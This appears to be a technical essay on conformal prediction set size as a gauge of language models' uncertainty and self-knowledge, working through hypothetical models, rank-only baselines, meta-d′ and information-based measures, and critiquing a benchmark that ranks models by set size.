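The forecaster with constant probabilities illustrates this, because those probabilities are exactly right for someone who cannot see which question is being asked. Seeing the question reduces the average size from 2 to 1.5, while the miss rate rises from 12.5% to 15%. Both sets of probabilities are correct for the information available, so D₁ and D₂ are zero. The actual reduction of 0.5 is within the theorem's range of 0.08 to 0.57. The range is wide because the information is worth 0.43 at the first cutoff and nothing at the second.

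This dependence on the cutoff also distinguishes set size from Claude Shannon's standard measure of information. Zhang and Bates prove that Shannon's measure is the average of I over all cutoffs from 0 to 1, whereas set size reflects only the cutoffs near the calibrated one. In one simulation, two sources of information were almost equal by Shannon's measure, but one shrank the sets more at coverage levels above 60% and the other shrank them more at lower levels.

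A similar calculation shows that averaging their loss for a model's sets over all cutoffs gives one plus the log loss, a proper scoring rule that penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Log loss therefore evaluates a model's probabilities at every cutoff, while average set size uses only the one calibration sets for that model. Exaggerated probabilities can thus increase the log loss without changing the sets.

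Zhang and Bates tested the theorem with a coverage target of 90% on 11 datasets: three simulations, four tables of measurements and four image collections. In the image tests, the classifier first received a blurred version and then the detail that blurring had removed. Reductions in set size sometimes fell outside the predicted limits in small samples, but the average violation approached zero as the samples grew. More calibration data narrowed the gap between the limits but did not close it, and with few calibration cases and many classes the limits were too wide to be useful.

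Only the simulations were a strict test, because the true probabilities were known only in them. For the real datasets, Zhang and Bates had to treat the models' own probabilities as correct, which sets D to zero. They describe these results as corroborating the theory, not validating it.

They also used set size to choose a classifier's input features. At each step they added the feature that most reduced the average set size, and they compared this method with choosing by Shannon's measure, by accuracy or at random. The results below, for one simulation and for CIFAR-100, use the probability score and are averaged over the steps.

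| Features chosen by | Simulation: set size | Simulation: accuracy | CIFAR-100: set size | CIFAR-100: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in set size | 2.24 | 75.0% | 12.7 | 46.6% |
| Shannon information | 2.45 | 76.7% | 13.8 | 45.8% |
| Accuracy | 3.61 | 76.8% | 12.9 | 46.7% |
| Chance | 3.05 | 67.2% | 14.2 | 45.4% |

In the simulation, choosing features for accuracy produced the most accurate classifier but also the largest sets, even larger than choosing features at random. Average set size therefore measures more than accuracy. However, Zhang and Bates designed the simulation to bring out differences between the two measures, using a few common classes and many rare ones. On CIFAR-100, the gap between the first and third rows is small.

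The theory covers only classification with the probability and adaptive scores. For the adaptive score, the limits include extra error terms that usually do not shrink as the calibration set grows. None of the 11 datasets involves a language model.

The theorem is also hard to use for comparing language models. It links set size to the value of extra information about each case, but two models given the same test receive the same questions, so I is zero. Any difference in average set size then comes from the models' errors and from calibration.

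### Questions with one settled answer

Most multiple-choice tests for language models consist of questions like the one about the Earth's atmosphere, which have one right answer that is not a matter of chance. The right option has a true probability of 1 and the others have 0. Under the best sets, the right option costs one slot and the wrong ones cost nothing, so H = 1 at every cutoff. The identity becomes

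average size = 1 + D − ε/λ

Here the questions contribute a constant, and the rest depends on the model and its calibration. This is only approximately true of real tests. If 5% of the questions had two equally defensible answers, H would rise to 1.05 at any cutoff of 0.5 or below.

D also depends on the cutoff, so it shouldn't simply replace set size as the measure of a model's faults. Suppose two models both miss 10% of right answers. The first has an average set size of 2.0 and a cutoff of 0.05, so D is 2.0 − 1 + 0.1/0.05 = 3.0. The second has a smaller average set size of 1.6, but a cutoff of 0.02, so D is 1.6 − 1 + 0.1/0.02 = 5.6. The second model's D is higher because each miss counts as 50 slots at its cutoff, compared with 20 for the first model.

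Splitting the average size into the coverage plus the average number of wrong options per set is simpler and avoids this problem. At 90% coverage, an average size of 2.0 means 1.1 wrong options per set. A perfect score would separate right options from wrong ones, as an answer key does, so the sets would contain no wrong options and their average size would be 0.9.

These results affect how set size is commonly interpreted as a measure of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, as when experts disagree about a blurred image, and epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of information. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) says its set sizes should mainly reflect aleatoric uncertainty, but notes that nobody has formalised the connection. This may be reasonable for galaxies that human annotators classify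 differently, but it cannot be right for questions with settled answers, because they have no aleatoric uncertainty.

A model's probabilities alone do not show which kind of uncertainty is present. In *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026) simulate a point halfway between two clusters of data and move the clusters closer together. The point becomes more ambiguous, but the model has more information about it. The model's probabilities stay even throughout, so their entropy does not change. To detect epistemic uncertainty, they instead train the model on the test case with a hypothetical label and measure how much its probability for that label rises. The probability rises more when the model has little relevant data. Split conformal prediction does not include this retraining.

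For settled questions, average set size measures how far a model's scores are from an answer key. Wrong options enter the sets when a model does not know the answers and spreads its probability accordingly. They also enter when it knows many of the answers but is confident on the wrong questions. Both raise the average, although only the second is a failure of self-knowledge.

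## Knowing the answer and knowing when one knows it

Comparing four hypothetical models can distinguish a lack of answers from misplaced confidence. Each model takes a long test with four options per question. The score is the probability score, α is 0.1, and the calibration set is large enough to make coverage exactly 90%. Options tied at the threshold are included in the set at random, at whatever rate brings coverage to 90%.

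| Model | What it gets right | Probabilities it gives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest | 1 for an answer it knows; 0.25 for every option when it guesses |
| B | Picks the right answer 70% of the time | Always 0.7 for its pick and 0.1 for each other option |
| C | Knows the same 60% as A and guesses the rest | 0.5 for an answer it knows and 1/6 for each other option; 0.9 for a guess and 1/30 for each other option |
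| D | Picks the right answer 95% of the time | Always 0.95 for its pick and 1/60 for each other option |

One guess in four is right, so models A and C have an accuracy of 60% + 10% = 70%, the same as B. When a model picks a wrong option, the right answer is equally likely to be any of the other three.

Model A knows the answer to 60% of the questions and guesses on the other 40%. The right answer scores 0 on the known questions and 0.75 on the guessed ones. The known questions give 60% coverage, so the remaining 30 percentage points must come from the guessed ones. The threshold is therefore 0.75, and the sets include three quarters of the options tied at that score. A known question gets one option and a guessed one gets 4 × 0.75 = 3 on average, so the average set size is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8.

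**Model B** gives its pick a score of 0.3 and every other option 0.9. The picks alone give 70% coverage. Reaching 90% takes another 20 of the remaining 30 points, so the threshold is 0.9 and the sets include two thirds of the options tied at that score. Every question therefore gets 1 + 3 × 2/3 = 3.0 options on average.

**Model C** gives the right answer a score of 0.1 after a lucky guess (10% of questions), 0.5 when it knows the answer (60%) and 0.967 after an unlucky guess (30%). The lucky guesses and known answers again give 70% coverage, so two thirds of the options at 0.967 must enter the sets to reach 90%. A guessed question gets three options on average, as with B. But on the questions C knows, the wrong options score 0.833, below the threshold, so all four options always enter. The average size is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6, the same as for random scores.

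Model D's picks score 0.05 and are right on 95% of questions, which is above the target. The threshold is therefore 0.05, and only 90/95 of the picks are included in the prediction sets. The average set size is about 0.95, and one set in 19 is empty.

### The same accuracy, different sets

Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated. When A reports a confidence of 1, it is always right, and when it reports 0.25, it is right a quarter of the time. B always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. Only A's confidence shows which answers to trust. This difference appears in their average set sizes, which are 1.8 for A and 3.0 for B, but not in their accuracy or calibration.

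Model C's confidence scores carry the same information as A's, but in reverse: they are higher when it guesses than when it knows the answer. Its sets are larger than those of B, whose scores carry no such information. The AUROC ranks the three models in the same order: 0.93 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.07 for C. In this comparison, the third premise works as its supporters intend.

### Different accuracy, reversed order

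Model D has the smallest prediction sets, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. Ranking the models by set size would still put D ahead of A. D's sets are small because its score separates the options within each question very well. When accuracy is free to vary, a score can therefore give small sets without tracking the model's reliability.

Better self-knowledge could not make A's average set as small as D's. The probability score adds options from most to least probable, so a set needs at least two options to cover a question that the model got wrong. With 70% accuracy and 90% coverage, the average size is at least 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.1. *C-Adapter* (2024) proves a general lower bound on average set size, which rises as the right answer appears less often among a classifier's top few options.

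The reversed order can matter to someone who uses the models for advice. Suppose a doctor would answer 90% of the questions correctly alone, including 90% of those on which A guesses. With D, the doctor does best to accept every answer, and is right 95% of the time. A is less accurate than D but helps this doctor more, because the doctor can accept the answers A is certain of and answer the rest alone, which gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 96%.

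Li and Steyvers (2025) call this an inversion scenario in *Beyond Accuracy* and work out when it occurs. In the simplest version of their theory, the accuracy of the final decisions depends on the person's own accuracy, the AI's accuracy, and how far apart the AI's confidence tends to be on right and wrong answers. If the person is only guessing, there is no inversion, because accepting all the AI's answers is always best. They also ran an experiment in which 110 people, advised by an AI, judged which colour of dot was most common in a noisy animation. People made better decisions when the AI's confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

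### Subtracting the rank-only baseline

One way to correct for accuracy is to compare a model's average set size with its rank-only baseline, which ignores confidence. *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking* (2023) shows that this baseline depends only on the model's top-k accuracies. Let T₁ be the share of questions whose right answer the model ranks first, T₂ the share whose right answer is in its top two, and so on, with T₀ = 0. If k is the smallest number for which Tₖ reaches the coverage target, then

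rank-only baseline = (k − 1) + (1 − α − Tₖ₋₁)/(Tₖ − Tₖ₋₁)

Every question gets the top k − 1 options, and the fraction is the share of questions that also get the next one. In an example from *Trustworthy Classification through Rank-Based Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024), a classifier's top two classes contain the right one 86% of the time and its top three 92%. For 90% coverage the baseline is 2 + 0.04/0.06 = 2.67. (The paper's own method uses the model's confidence in its third class, instead of chance, to decide which cases get a third option.)

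Models A, B and C all have top-k accuracies of 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% for k = 1 to 4, so their baseline is three options for every question. The baseline for D is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95 options. The gain is the baseline minus the actual average set size.

| Model | Accuracy | Average size | Rank-only baseline | Gain | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.93 |
| B | 70% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.50 |
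| C | 70% | 3.6 | 3.0 | −0.6 | 0.07 |
| D | 95% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.50 |

The gain puts D level with B, where it belongs, and below A.

The parts of this correction have been published, but nobody seems to have used it to rank language models. *Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission* (2020) compares conformal sets with fixed top-k sets, which it criticises for treating easy and hard cases alike. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) notes that well-designed conformal sets are smaller on average than top-k sets with the same coverage. Both papers compare ways of building sets, not the self-knowledge of different models.

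*Classification Under Ambiguity* (Lorieul, Joly and Shasha, 2021) defines "adaptive gain", the measure closest to the gain over the rank-only baseline. Adaptive gain is how much the error rate falls when set size can vary from case to case but the average size stays fixed. In one of the paper's examples, a third of the cases have one possible label, a third have two equally likely labels, and a third have three. Giving every case two labels misses the right one in 1/9 of all cases. Sets of one, two and three labels have the same average size and always include the right label. If every case had two likely labels, varying the size would not help. Adaptive gain is never negative because it uses the true probabilities, whereas the gain over the rank-only baseline uses the model's own probabilities and can be negative, as it is for C.

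*Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) suggests another adjustment, setting α at half each model's error rate instead of using the same α for every model. That makes α 0.15 for models A, B and C, and 0.025 for D. The average set sizes become 1.6 for A, 2.5 for B, 3.4 for C and 2.5 for D, so B and D are equal again. However, the sets no longer offer the same guarantee, since D's have 97.5% coverage and the others' have 85%. Accuracy also still affects the set sizes of models that have self-knowledge. A model like A that knew 80% of the answers would have an average size of 1.3, although it would be no better than A at telling what it knows from what it guesses.

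Some researchers combine accuracy and set size instead of separating them. *Beyond the Score* (2025), which tests language models as essay graders, reports an index, UAcc, equal to accuracy × √(number of options/average set size). Model A would get 1.04 and D 1.95. The index counts D's accuracy twice, because accuracy also makes D's sets smaller.

The gain has its own limits:

- **It needs room.** Sets with 90% coverage contain at least 0.9 options on average, so the gain for a model with D's accuracy can never exceed 0.05. An easy test with a loose target reveals almost nothing about an accurate model's self-knowledge.
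- **It still varies with accuracy.** At α = 0.1, a model like A that knew 80% of the answers would have a baseline of 2.0, an average size of 1.2 and a gain of 0.8, compared with 1.2 for A.
- **It depends on α.** At α = 0.3, models A, B and C all have an average size of 1.0, and the gain is zero for all three. B and C then reach the target with only the top option for each question. A reaches it with one option for each question it knows and a quarter of the tied options on the rest, which is also one per question on average.
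- **It includes knowledge about the other options.** Imagine a model that always gives its pick 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. On half the questions it correctly narrows the alternatives to one, and on the other half it spreads the remaining 0.4 over all three. Its AUROC is 0.5, yet its average size is 2.25 against a baseline of 2.5. The gain of 0.25 comes from knowing which options to rule out, not from knowing when its pick is right.

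### How psychologists correct for ability

Psychologists who study confidence face the same confound. They call the answer to a question a type-1 judgement, and the judgement of whether that answer is right a type-2 judgement. Type-2 sensitivity, called discrimination in the earlier sections, tends to be higher in people who are better at the task, even if they are no better at judging themselves.

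Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions under noise, explains why. Suppose the task is to say whether someone has deleted the word "the" from a sentence. Each sentence gives the subject some amount of evidence for a deletion, and the subject answers "yes" when the evidence passes a cutoff. The theory assumes that the evidence follows one normal distribution for altered sentences and another for intact ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between their means is called d′ ("d-prime") and measures ability at the task:

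d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of altered sentences that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate is the share of intact ones that do. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations. With 84% hits and 16% false alarms, d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2.

An ideal observer bases confidence on how far the evidence lies from the cutoff. With a larger d′, the evidence behind right answers tends to lie further from the cutoff, while the evidence behind errors stays close to it, so confidence separates the two groups better. An ideal observer with a d′ of 1 and no bias towards either answer is right 69% of the time and has an AUROC of about 0.66. With a d′ of 2, the figures are 84% and about 0.80. Both observers make full use of their evidence, so the difference in AUROC is due only to ability.

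Meta-d′ is designed to remove this effect. Researchers record how often each level of confidence accompanies right and wrong answers. Meta-d′ is the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce that pattern. Dividing it by the subject's actual d′ gives the M-ratio, a measure of metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings use all the information behind the answers. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) describes ratios below 1 as "under-monitoring". According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a ratio above 1 means that confidence draws on information beyond what drove the answer.

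### Metacognitive efficiency in language models

Servajean and Servajean applied this method to three language models, asking for an answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5. In one task, the models judged whether a text's sentiment was positive or negative (20,000 trials). In the other two, they judged whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a "the" (10,000 trials each).

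| Task | Model | d′ | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Speech or writing | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Speech or writing | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
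| Missing "the" | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Missing "the" | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine M-ratios are significantly below 1, so every model's ratings lost some of the information behind its answers. GPT-5's AUROC fell from 0.87 on sentiment to 0.73 on speech and writing, but its M-ratio hardly changed. The second task was harder for it, but its ratings reflected about the same share of the evidence it had, so the lower AUROC does not indicate a loss of self-knowledge. The two measures can also produce opposite rankings. Mistral on speech and writing has a lower AUROC than DeepSeek on sentiment (0.67 against 0.80) but a higher M-ratio (0.77 against 0.69).

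These results are more favourable than those in the literature as a whole. In their survey, Liu and colleagues find that the sensitivity and efficiency of language models are generally weak to moderate. They also describe work by Sha and colleagues in which long chains of reasoning made models more accurate but worse at judging their own answers. If so, longer reasoning could shrink a model's prediction sets by making it more accurate, even as its self-knowledge declined.

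Servajean and Servajean cite recent evidence that the M-ratio is not entirely independent of ability, or of a general tendency towards high or low confidence. It also requires a task with two possible answers, whereas most tests of language models have four or more options or let the model answer freely. One method in the survey, Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition, meets this requirement by turning multiple-choice questions into two-choice ones.

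Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, calculated M-ratios without such a conversion. They asked six models for answers and confidence ratings on general-knowledge questions from MMLU, school mathematics problems and questions about common misconceptions. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, the ratios ranged from 0.62 for Qwen3-30B to 0.92 for GPT-5.2. However, Dai and Wang derived both d′ and meta-d′ from the confidence the models gave to their right and wrong answers. Dividing one by the other therefore does not remove the effect of ability, which makes the ranking of the six models hard to interpret.

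Their comparisons of each model across rating scales are easier to trust, because accuracy stayed stable. The three most common ratings made up at least 78% of each model's responses, and most ratings were round numbers. Changing the scale to 0–20 raised every model's M-ratio by 0.03 to 0.07. A scale from 60 to 100 lowered it sharply, to 0.69 for GPT-5.2 and 0.43 for Qwen3-30B. A model's apparent self-knowledge therefore depends partly on the scale researchers use to ask for its confidence.

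### A measure based on information

Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, originally used the M-ratio on free-form questions but later withdrew it because the ratio is close to 1 by construction when right and wrong answers stand in for the two alternatives, since d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table. The remaining variation in Cacioli's data mostly reflected whether confidence was more spread out on right answers or on wrong ones.

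The replacement is a measure from information theory:

efficiency = I(correctness; confidence)/H(correctness)

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right for someone who knows only the model's accuracy, and I is how much that uncertainty falls when they also see the model's confidence. The ratio I/H is 0 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if it removes all the uncertainty. The measure works with any number of answer options and does not assume normal distributions.

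For the imagined model A, H is 0.88 bits. Seeing its confidence removes all the uncertainty on the questions it knows and leaves 0.81 bits on the 40% it guesses, an average of 0.32 bits over all questions. The efficiency is (0.88 − 0.32)/0.88 = 0.63. Models B and D get 0. Model C gets 0.63, the same as A, because its confidence is just as informative to anyone who knows it is reversed. Unlike set size and the AUROC, this measure does not penalise C for the reversal. The choice of measure depends on whether the aim is to measure the information in a model's confidence or whether the model reports it the right way round, since someone outside the model could correct a reversal.

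Cacioli tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, a collection of short-answer questions. Each model answered every question at seven temperatures (settings that control how randomly it chooses words), for a total of 224,000 answers. Cacioli measured confidence by the average log-probability of the words in the answer.

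An earlier version of the paper reported that the four models' efficiency on TriviaQA was in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy. Cacioli then found that the grading program often missed right answers inside longer sentences, which penalised wordy models. Compared with human graders, it had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. The regraded TriviaQA results follow.

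| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Efficiency before | Efficiency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 42.8% | 47.8% | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.7% | 56.0% | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.3% | 58.4% | 0.276 | 0.263 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 60.0% | 62.7% | 0.143 | 0.151 |

Mistral fell from first place in efficiency to third. The rank correlation between efficiency and accuracy weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on TriviaQA, and on Natural Questions it was zero. With only four models, a correlation of 0.80 or more in either direction would arise by chance one time in three. The revised text still describes Gemma-2 as the least informative model on both collections, but its corrected figures put Mistral last on Natural Questions, at 0.085 against Gemma-2's 0.108. Some grading errors remain, and they still affect some models more than others.

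Other findings still held after the regrading. Efficiency differed by a factor of two between models on TriviaQA, and every model's confidence was least informative on science and technology. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered accuracy but left efficiency almost unchanged in three of the four models. This is good evidence that accuracy and self-knowledge can vary separately in real models, as they do in the hypothetical ones.

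Multiple-choice tests avoid this grading problem because the program only has to check a letter. The TriviaQA comparison by Ye and colleagues required an exact match with the reference answer, so a wordy model could have scored lower on both accuracy and coverage than a terse model that was right just as often.

Moran and Whiting compared models in pairs instead of giving each an efficiency score. They asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six test collections, and checked whether the more confident model in each pair did better on questions where the two differed in confidence. The more confident model had a slight tendency to do better. But a stronger model that says "yes" more often than a weaker one will show this pattern even if it cannot tell which questions it can answer. The tendency disappeared once Moran and Whiting controlled for the models' overall success rates.

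## Benchmarks that rank language models by set size

Ranking language models by average set size goes back to the 2024 benchmark of Ye and colleagues, which covered 17 open models. In a talk on the paper, they said that language models "should be aware of what they are unsure about", so the team had something close to self-knowledge in mind.

### How the benchmark works

The benchmark has five tasks of 10,000 questions each. Models answer exam questions from MMLU, answer questions about short everyday stories, choose the most likely continuation of a described event (a test of common sense), choose a reply in a dialogue, and choose a summary of a news article.

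Every question has six options. The exam, reading and commonsense questions originally had four. The dialogue and summary questions had two, so the researchers took two more at random from other questions. They then added "I don't know" and "None of the above", which are never the right answer, to every question.

The researchers gave each model the question, its options and one to five worked examples, then recorded the probabilities it assigned to the letters A to F. They used half of the questions for calibration and half for testing, with α = 0.1. The published figures are averages across two scores (the probability score and the adaptive score) and three wordings of the prompt. The researchers added the model's top answer to any empty prediction set, so every set has at least one option.

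Ye and colleagues preferred set size to entropy because entropy doesn't depend on whether the model is right. For InternLM-7B, they converted entropy into an equivalent number of options, which averaged 3.40, almost the same as the average conformal set size of 3.41. But the entropy-based sets contained the right answer for 83% of the exam questions and 96% of the commonsense questions, while the conformal sets contained it for between 90% and 93% of the questions on each of the five tasks.

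The main comparison has 11 models with 6 to 14 billion parameters. These are their averages over the five tasks.

| Model | Accuracy | Average set size | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 74.0% | 2.17 | 92.9% |
| Yi-6B | 69.0% | 2.36 | 92.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 65.7% | 2.38 | 92.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.1% | 2.43 | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | 60.4% | 2.56 | 91.6% |
| Qwen-7B | 59.9% | 2.63 | 92.1% |
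| InternLM-7B | 49.3% | 3.41 | 91.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 46.5% | 3.09 | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 45.9% | 3.13 | 90.5% |
| MPT-7B | 27.2% | 3.57 | 90.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 24.8% | 3.75 | 90.2% |

Ye and colleagues conclude from these and some further results that more accurate models and larger models may be less certain, and that instruction tuning tends to reduce certainty.

The first version of the paper also combined the two measurements in a metric called UAcc, accuracy divided by average set size and multiplied by the square root of the number of options. (The essay-grading index of the same name puts the set size under the square root as well.) On the averages above, Llama-2-7B would move ahead of InternLM-7B, with a UAcc of 36.9 to 35.4. The metric would also widen the gap between strong and weak models. Qwen-14B is three times as accurate as Falcon-7B, but its UAcc would be five times as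 high. The final version of the paper drops the metric.

### Two rankings that mostly agree

The models in the table rank in nearly the same order by accuracy and by average set size, which gives little support to the idea that accuracy and certainty diverge. The six most accurate models have the six smallest average set sizes, in the same order. InternLM-7B ranks seventh by accuracy but ninth by set size, and Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-7B each rank one place higher by set size than by accuracy.

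Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the models' order by accuracy matches their order by set size. Here it is 1 if the most accurate model has the smallest sets, the second most accurate has the second smallest, and so on, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. It is 0.97 for the 11 averages and 0.98 for all 17 models, which include some with up to 72 billion parameters.

Agreement this close is easier to get when models differ a lot in accuracy, and these range from guessing to answering three in four questions correctly. Averaging over five tasks also smooths out exceptions, and the correlations for single tasks (middle column) are lower. Ye and colleagues also report set sizes without the two added options, and the last column uses those.

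| Task | Correlation with six options | Correlation without the added two |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Reading | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Common sense | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Dialogue | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Summarisation | 0.81 | 0.85 |

(Both columns use accuracy on the six-option questions. That should matter little, because no model chose an added option on more than 3% of questions on average.)

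A high correlation with accuracy does not prove that set size measures only accuracy, because better models might also have better self-knowledge. A set-size ranking that nearly repeats the accuracy ranking is not enough to tell these explanations apart. Models that rank differently on the two measures are more useful for this.

### The reversals

Ye and colleagues point out four pairs of models in which the much more accurate model also has larger prediction sets. Each cell in the table below gives the more accurate model first.

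| Task | Models and accuracy | Published set size | Probability score only | Without the added options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | InternLM-7B (43.7%), MPT-7B (24.4%) | 3.63, 3.59 | 3.54, 3.62 | 3.13, 3.75 |
| Exam questions | Qwen-7B (55.2%), Llama-2-7B (45.6%) | 3.26, 3.20 | 2.82, 3.05 | 2.78, 3.45 |
| Common sense | Qwen-14B (91.0%), Yi-6B (76.5%) | 2.02, 1.88 | 1.01, 1.53 | 1.54, 1.77 |
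| Summarisation | InternLM-7B (34.4%), Falcon-7B (24.7%) | 4.47, 3.92 | 4.43, 3.93 | 3.69, 3.77 |

The dialogue pair has the largest gap in accuracy, 19 percentage points, but the sets differ by only 0.04 options. MPT-7B's accuracy of 24% is what guessing among the four original and borrowed options would give. Its average set size is also consistent with guessing, since random scores over four options give 3.6. MPT-7B seems to have learned that the last two options are never right, perhaps from the worked examples, and nothing else about the questions. For scores like these, raising coverage by one percentage point adds 0.04 options to the average set, which is the entire difference between the two models.

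InternLM-7B does much better than guessing, so its large sets need another explanation. One is that they include the added options, which are never right. Its summarisation sets average 4.47 options, and only four options are ever right, so the sets must include an average of at least 0.47 added ones. When the researchers removed the added options, InternLM-7B's average fell to 3.69 on summarisation and 3.13 on dialogue, and all four reversals disappeared. The comparison gives set sizes without coverage, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but three of the four now clearly point the other way.

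Counting "I don't know" against a model is also odd, because a model that moves probability to this option when it is unsure shows some self-knowledge. The option is always wrong, so keeping it in the set only makes the set larger. *Knowing When to Abstain* likewise found that adding an option to abstain usually made prediction sets larger on medical questions. Ye and colleagues argue that their added options make the tasks harder without making the assessment less reliable. Their argument is fair for the averages, which change little, but not for the pairs they chose as examples.

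The commonsense reversal comes from the adaptive score. Qwen-14B's sets average an almost perfect 1.01 options with the probability score but 3.03 with the adaptive score, compared with 2.22 for Yi-6B. The adaptive score of a model's top answer is that answer's probability, so a right answer with a probability of 0.999 scores worse than a right answer with 0.6. A model that is usually right and very confident therefore gets a threshold close to 1. On questions where it is less confident, it has to include more options to reach that total probability.

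The adaptive score also raised the coverage of the stronger models. With the probability score, all 11 models had average coverage between 89.9% and 90.7%. With the adaptive score, average coverage ranged from 90.1% for MPT-7B to 95.2% for Qwen-14B, which reached 99.2% on the commonsense task. With 5,000 test questions, an excess of nine points is too large to be chance, and it probably comes from the rule for empty sets. Under the adaptive score, a set is empty when the top answer's probability is above the threshold, so these top answers are the model's most confident, and nearly all of them are right. Putting them back into the sets raises coverage well above the target.

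Refilling a set adds only one option, so it accounts for about 0.1 of Qwen-14B's average of 3.03 options. The high threshold accounts for most of the rest. Still, the argument from set size depends on comparing models at the same coverage, and the published averages are for strong models at 92% or 93% coverage and weak ones at 90%.

One reversal remains after all these checks, though Ye and colleagues do not highlight it. On summarisation, Qwen-7B answers 32.5% of questions correctly and Llama-2-7B 45.6%, but Qwen-7B has smaller sets, averaging 2.92 options against 3.30. The order is the same when either score is used alone, and also when the added options are removed (2.84 against 2.93).

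The design of the task suggests a simpler explanation than better self-knowledge in a weaker model, though that remains possible. Two of the four summaries belong to other articles, so a model can rule them out by topic. The hard part is choosing between the original two, one accurate and one with made-up details. If a model always ruled out the borrowed summaries but picked the accurate one only 32.5% of the time, the right answer would always be in its top two, and its rank-only baseline would be 1 + (0.9 − 0.325)/(1 − 0.325) = 1.85. It would have low accuracy and small sets even if it couldn't tell when it was right. The dialogue task also has borrowed options, and the rankings still agree least on these two tasks after the added options are removed.

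### Larger models

The evidence that larger models can be less certain has similar problems. In the Qwen series, which runs from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, prediction sets generally shrink as models grow to 14 billion parameters and change less after that. Ye and colleagues point to three exceptions in this series and a fourth in the Yi series.

Larger models sometimes have larger sets than smaller models in the same family. The difference is slight between Qwen-7B and Qwen-1.8B on exam questions (3.26 against 3.20) and between Yi-34B and Yi-6B on the commonsense task (1.90 against 1.88). Qwen-72B has larger sets than Qwen-14B on dialogue (2.09 against 1.94) and on reading (1.90 against 1.74). Without the added options, only the reading difference remains (1.52 against 1.41). It probably comes from the adaptive score, because Qwen-14B has the minimum set size of 1.00 on reading with the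 probability score, and Qwen-72B is more accurate.

GPT-4 fits the general pattern. It answered 81.8% of the exam questions correctly and had an average set size of 1.65, compared with 70.3% and 2.43 for Qwen-72B and 63.0% and 3.05 for GPT-3.5. All three models' probabilities were estimated from 50 sampled answers per question.

Researchers see the same trend with other measures of uncertainty. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) compares models of different sizes on trivia, school mathematics and programming, and finds that larger models tend to be more accurate and less uncertain. These results don't establish its conclusion that larger models are better calibrated, because a model can become less uncertain without its confidence matching its accuracy any better.

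### Evidence from single models

Comparing questions within one model avoids the problem that models differ in accuracy, and here the benchmark supports set size as a sign of self-knowledge. Ye and colleagues grouped the exam questions by the size of InternLM-7B's prediction set and measured the model's accuracy in each group.

| Set size | Accuracy, probability score | Accuracy, adaptive score |
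|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.4% | 92.7% |
| 2 | 59.8% | 82.2% |
| 3 | 40.6% | 63.7% |
| 4 | 40.1% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| 6 | 13.4% | no such sets |

InternLM-7B is right on 48% of these questions overall. If its probabilities held no information about when it is right, accuracy would be about 48% in every row. Instead, accuracy falls from 80% to 13%, which is good evidence of discrimination, even though the model ranks only ninth of 11 by average set size.

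Some of the published averages, combined with accuracy and coverage, also provide evidence of this kind. On the reading task, Yi-6B's top answer is right 86.0% of the time. With the probability score, its sets have 90.0% coverage and an average size of 1.12. No set is empty, so at most 12% of them have more than one option. Only these larger sets can contain a right answer that the model did not rank first, so they must account for the four percentage points by which coverage exceeds accuracy. Yi-6B's larger sets therefore fall disproportionately on its mistakes, since its top answer is wrong on at least 4 out of every 12 questions with larger sets, or a third, compared with 14% of all questions.

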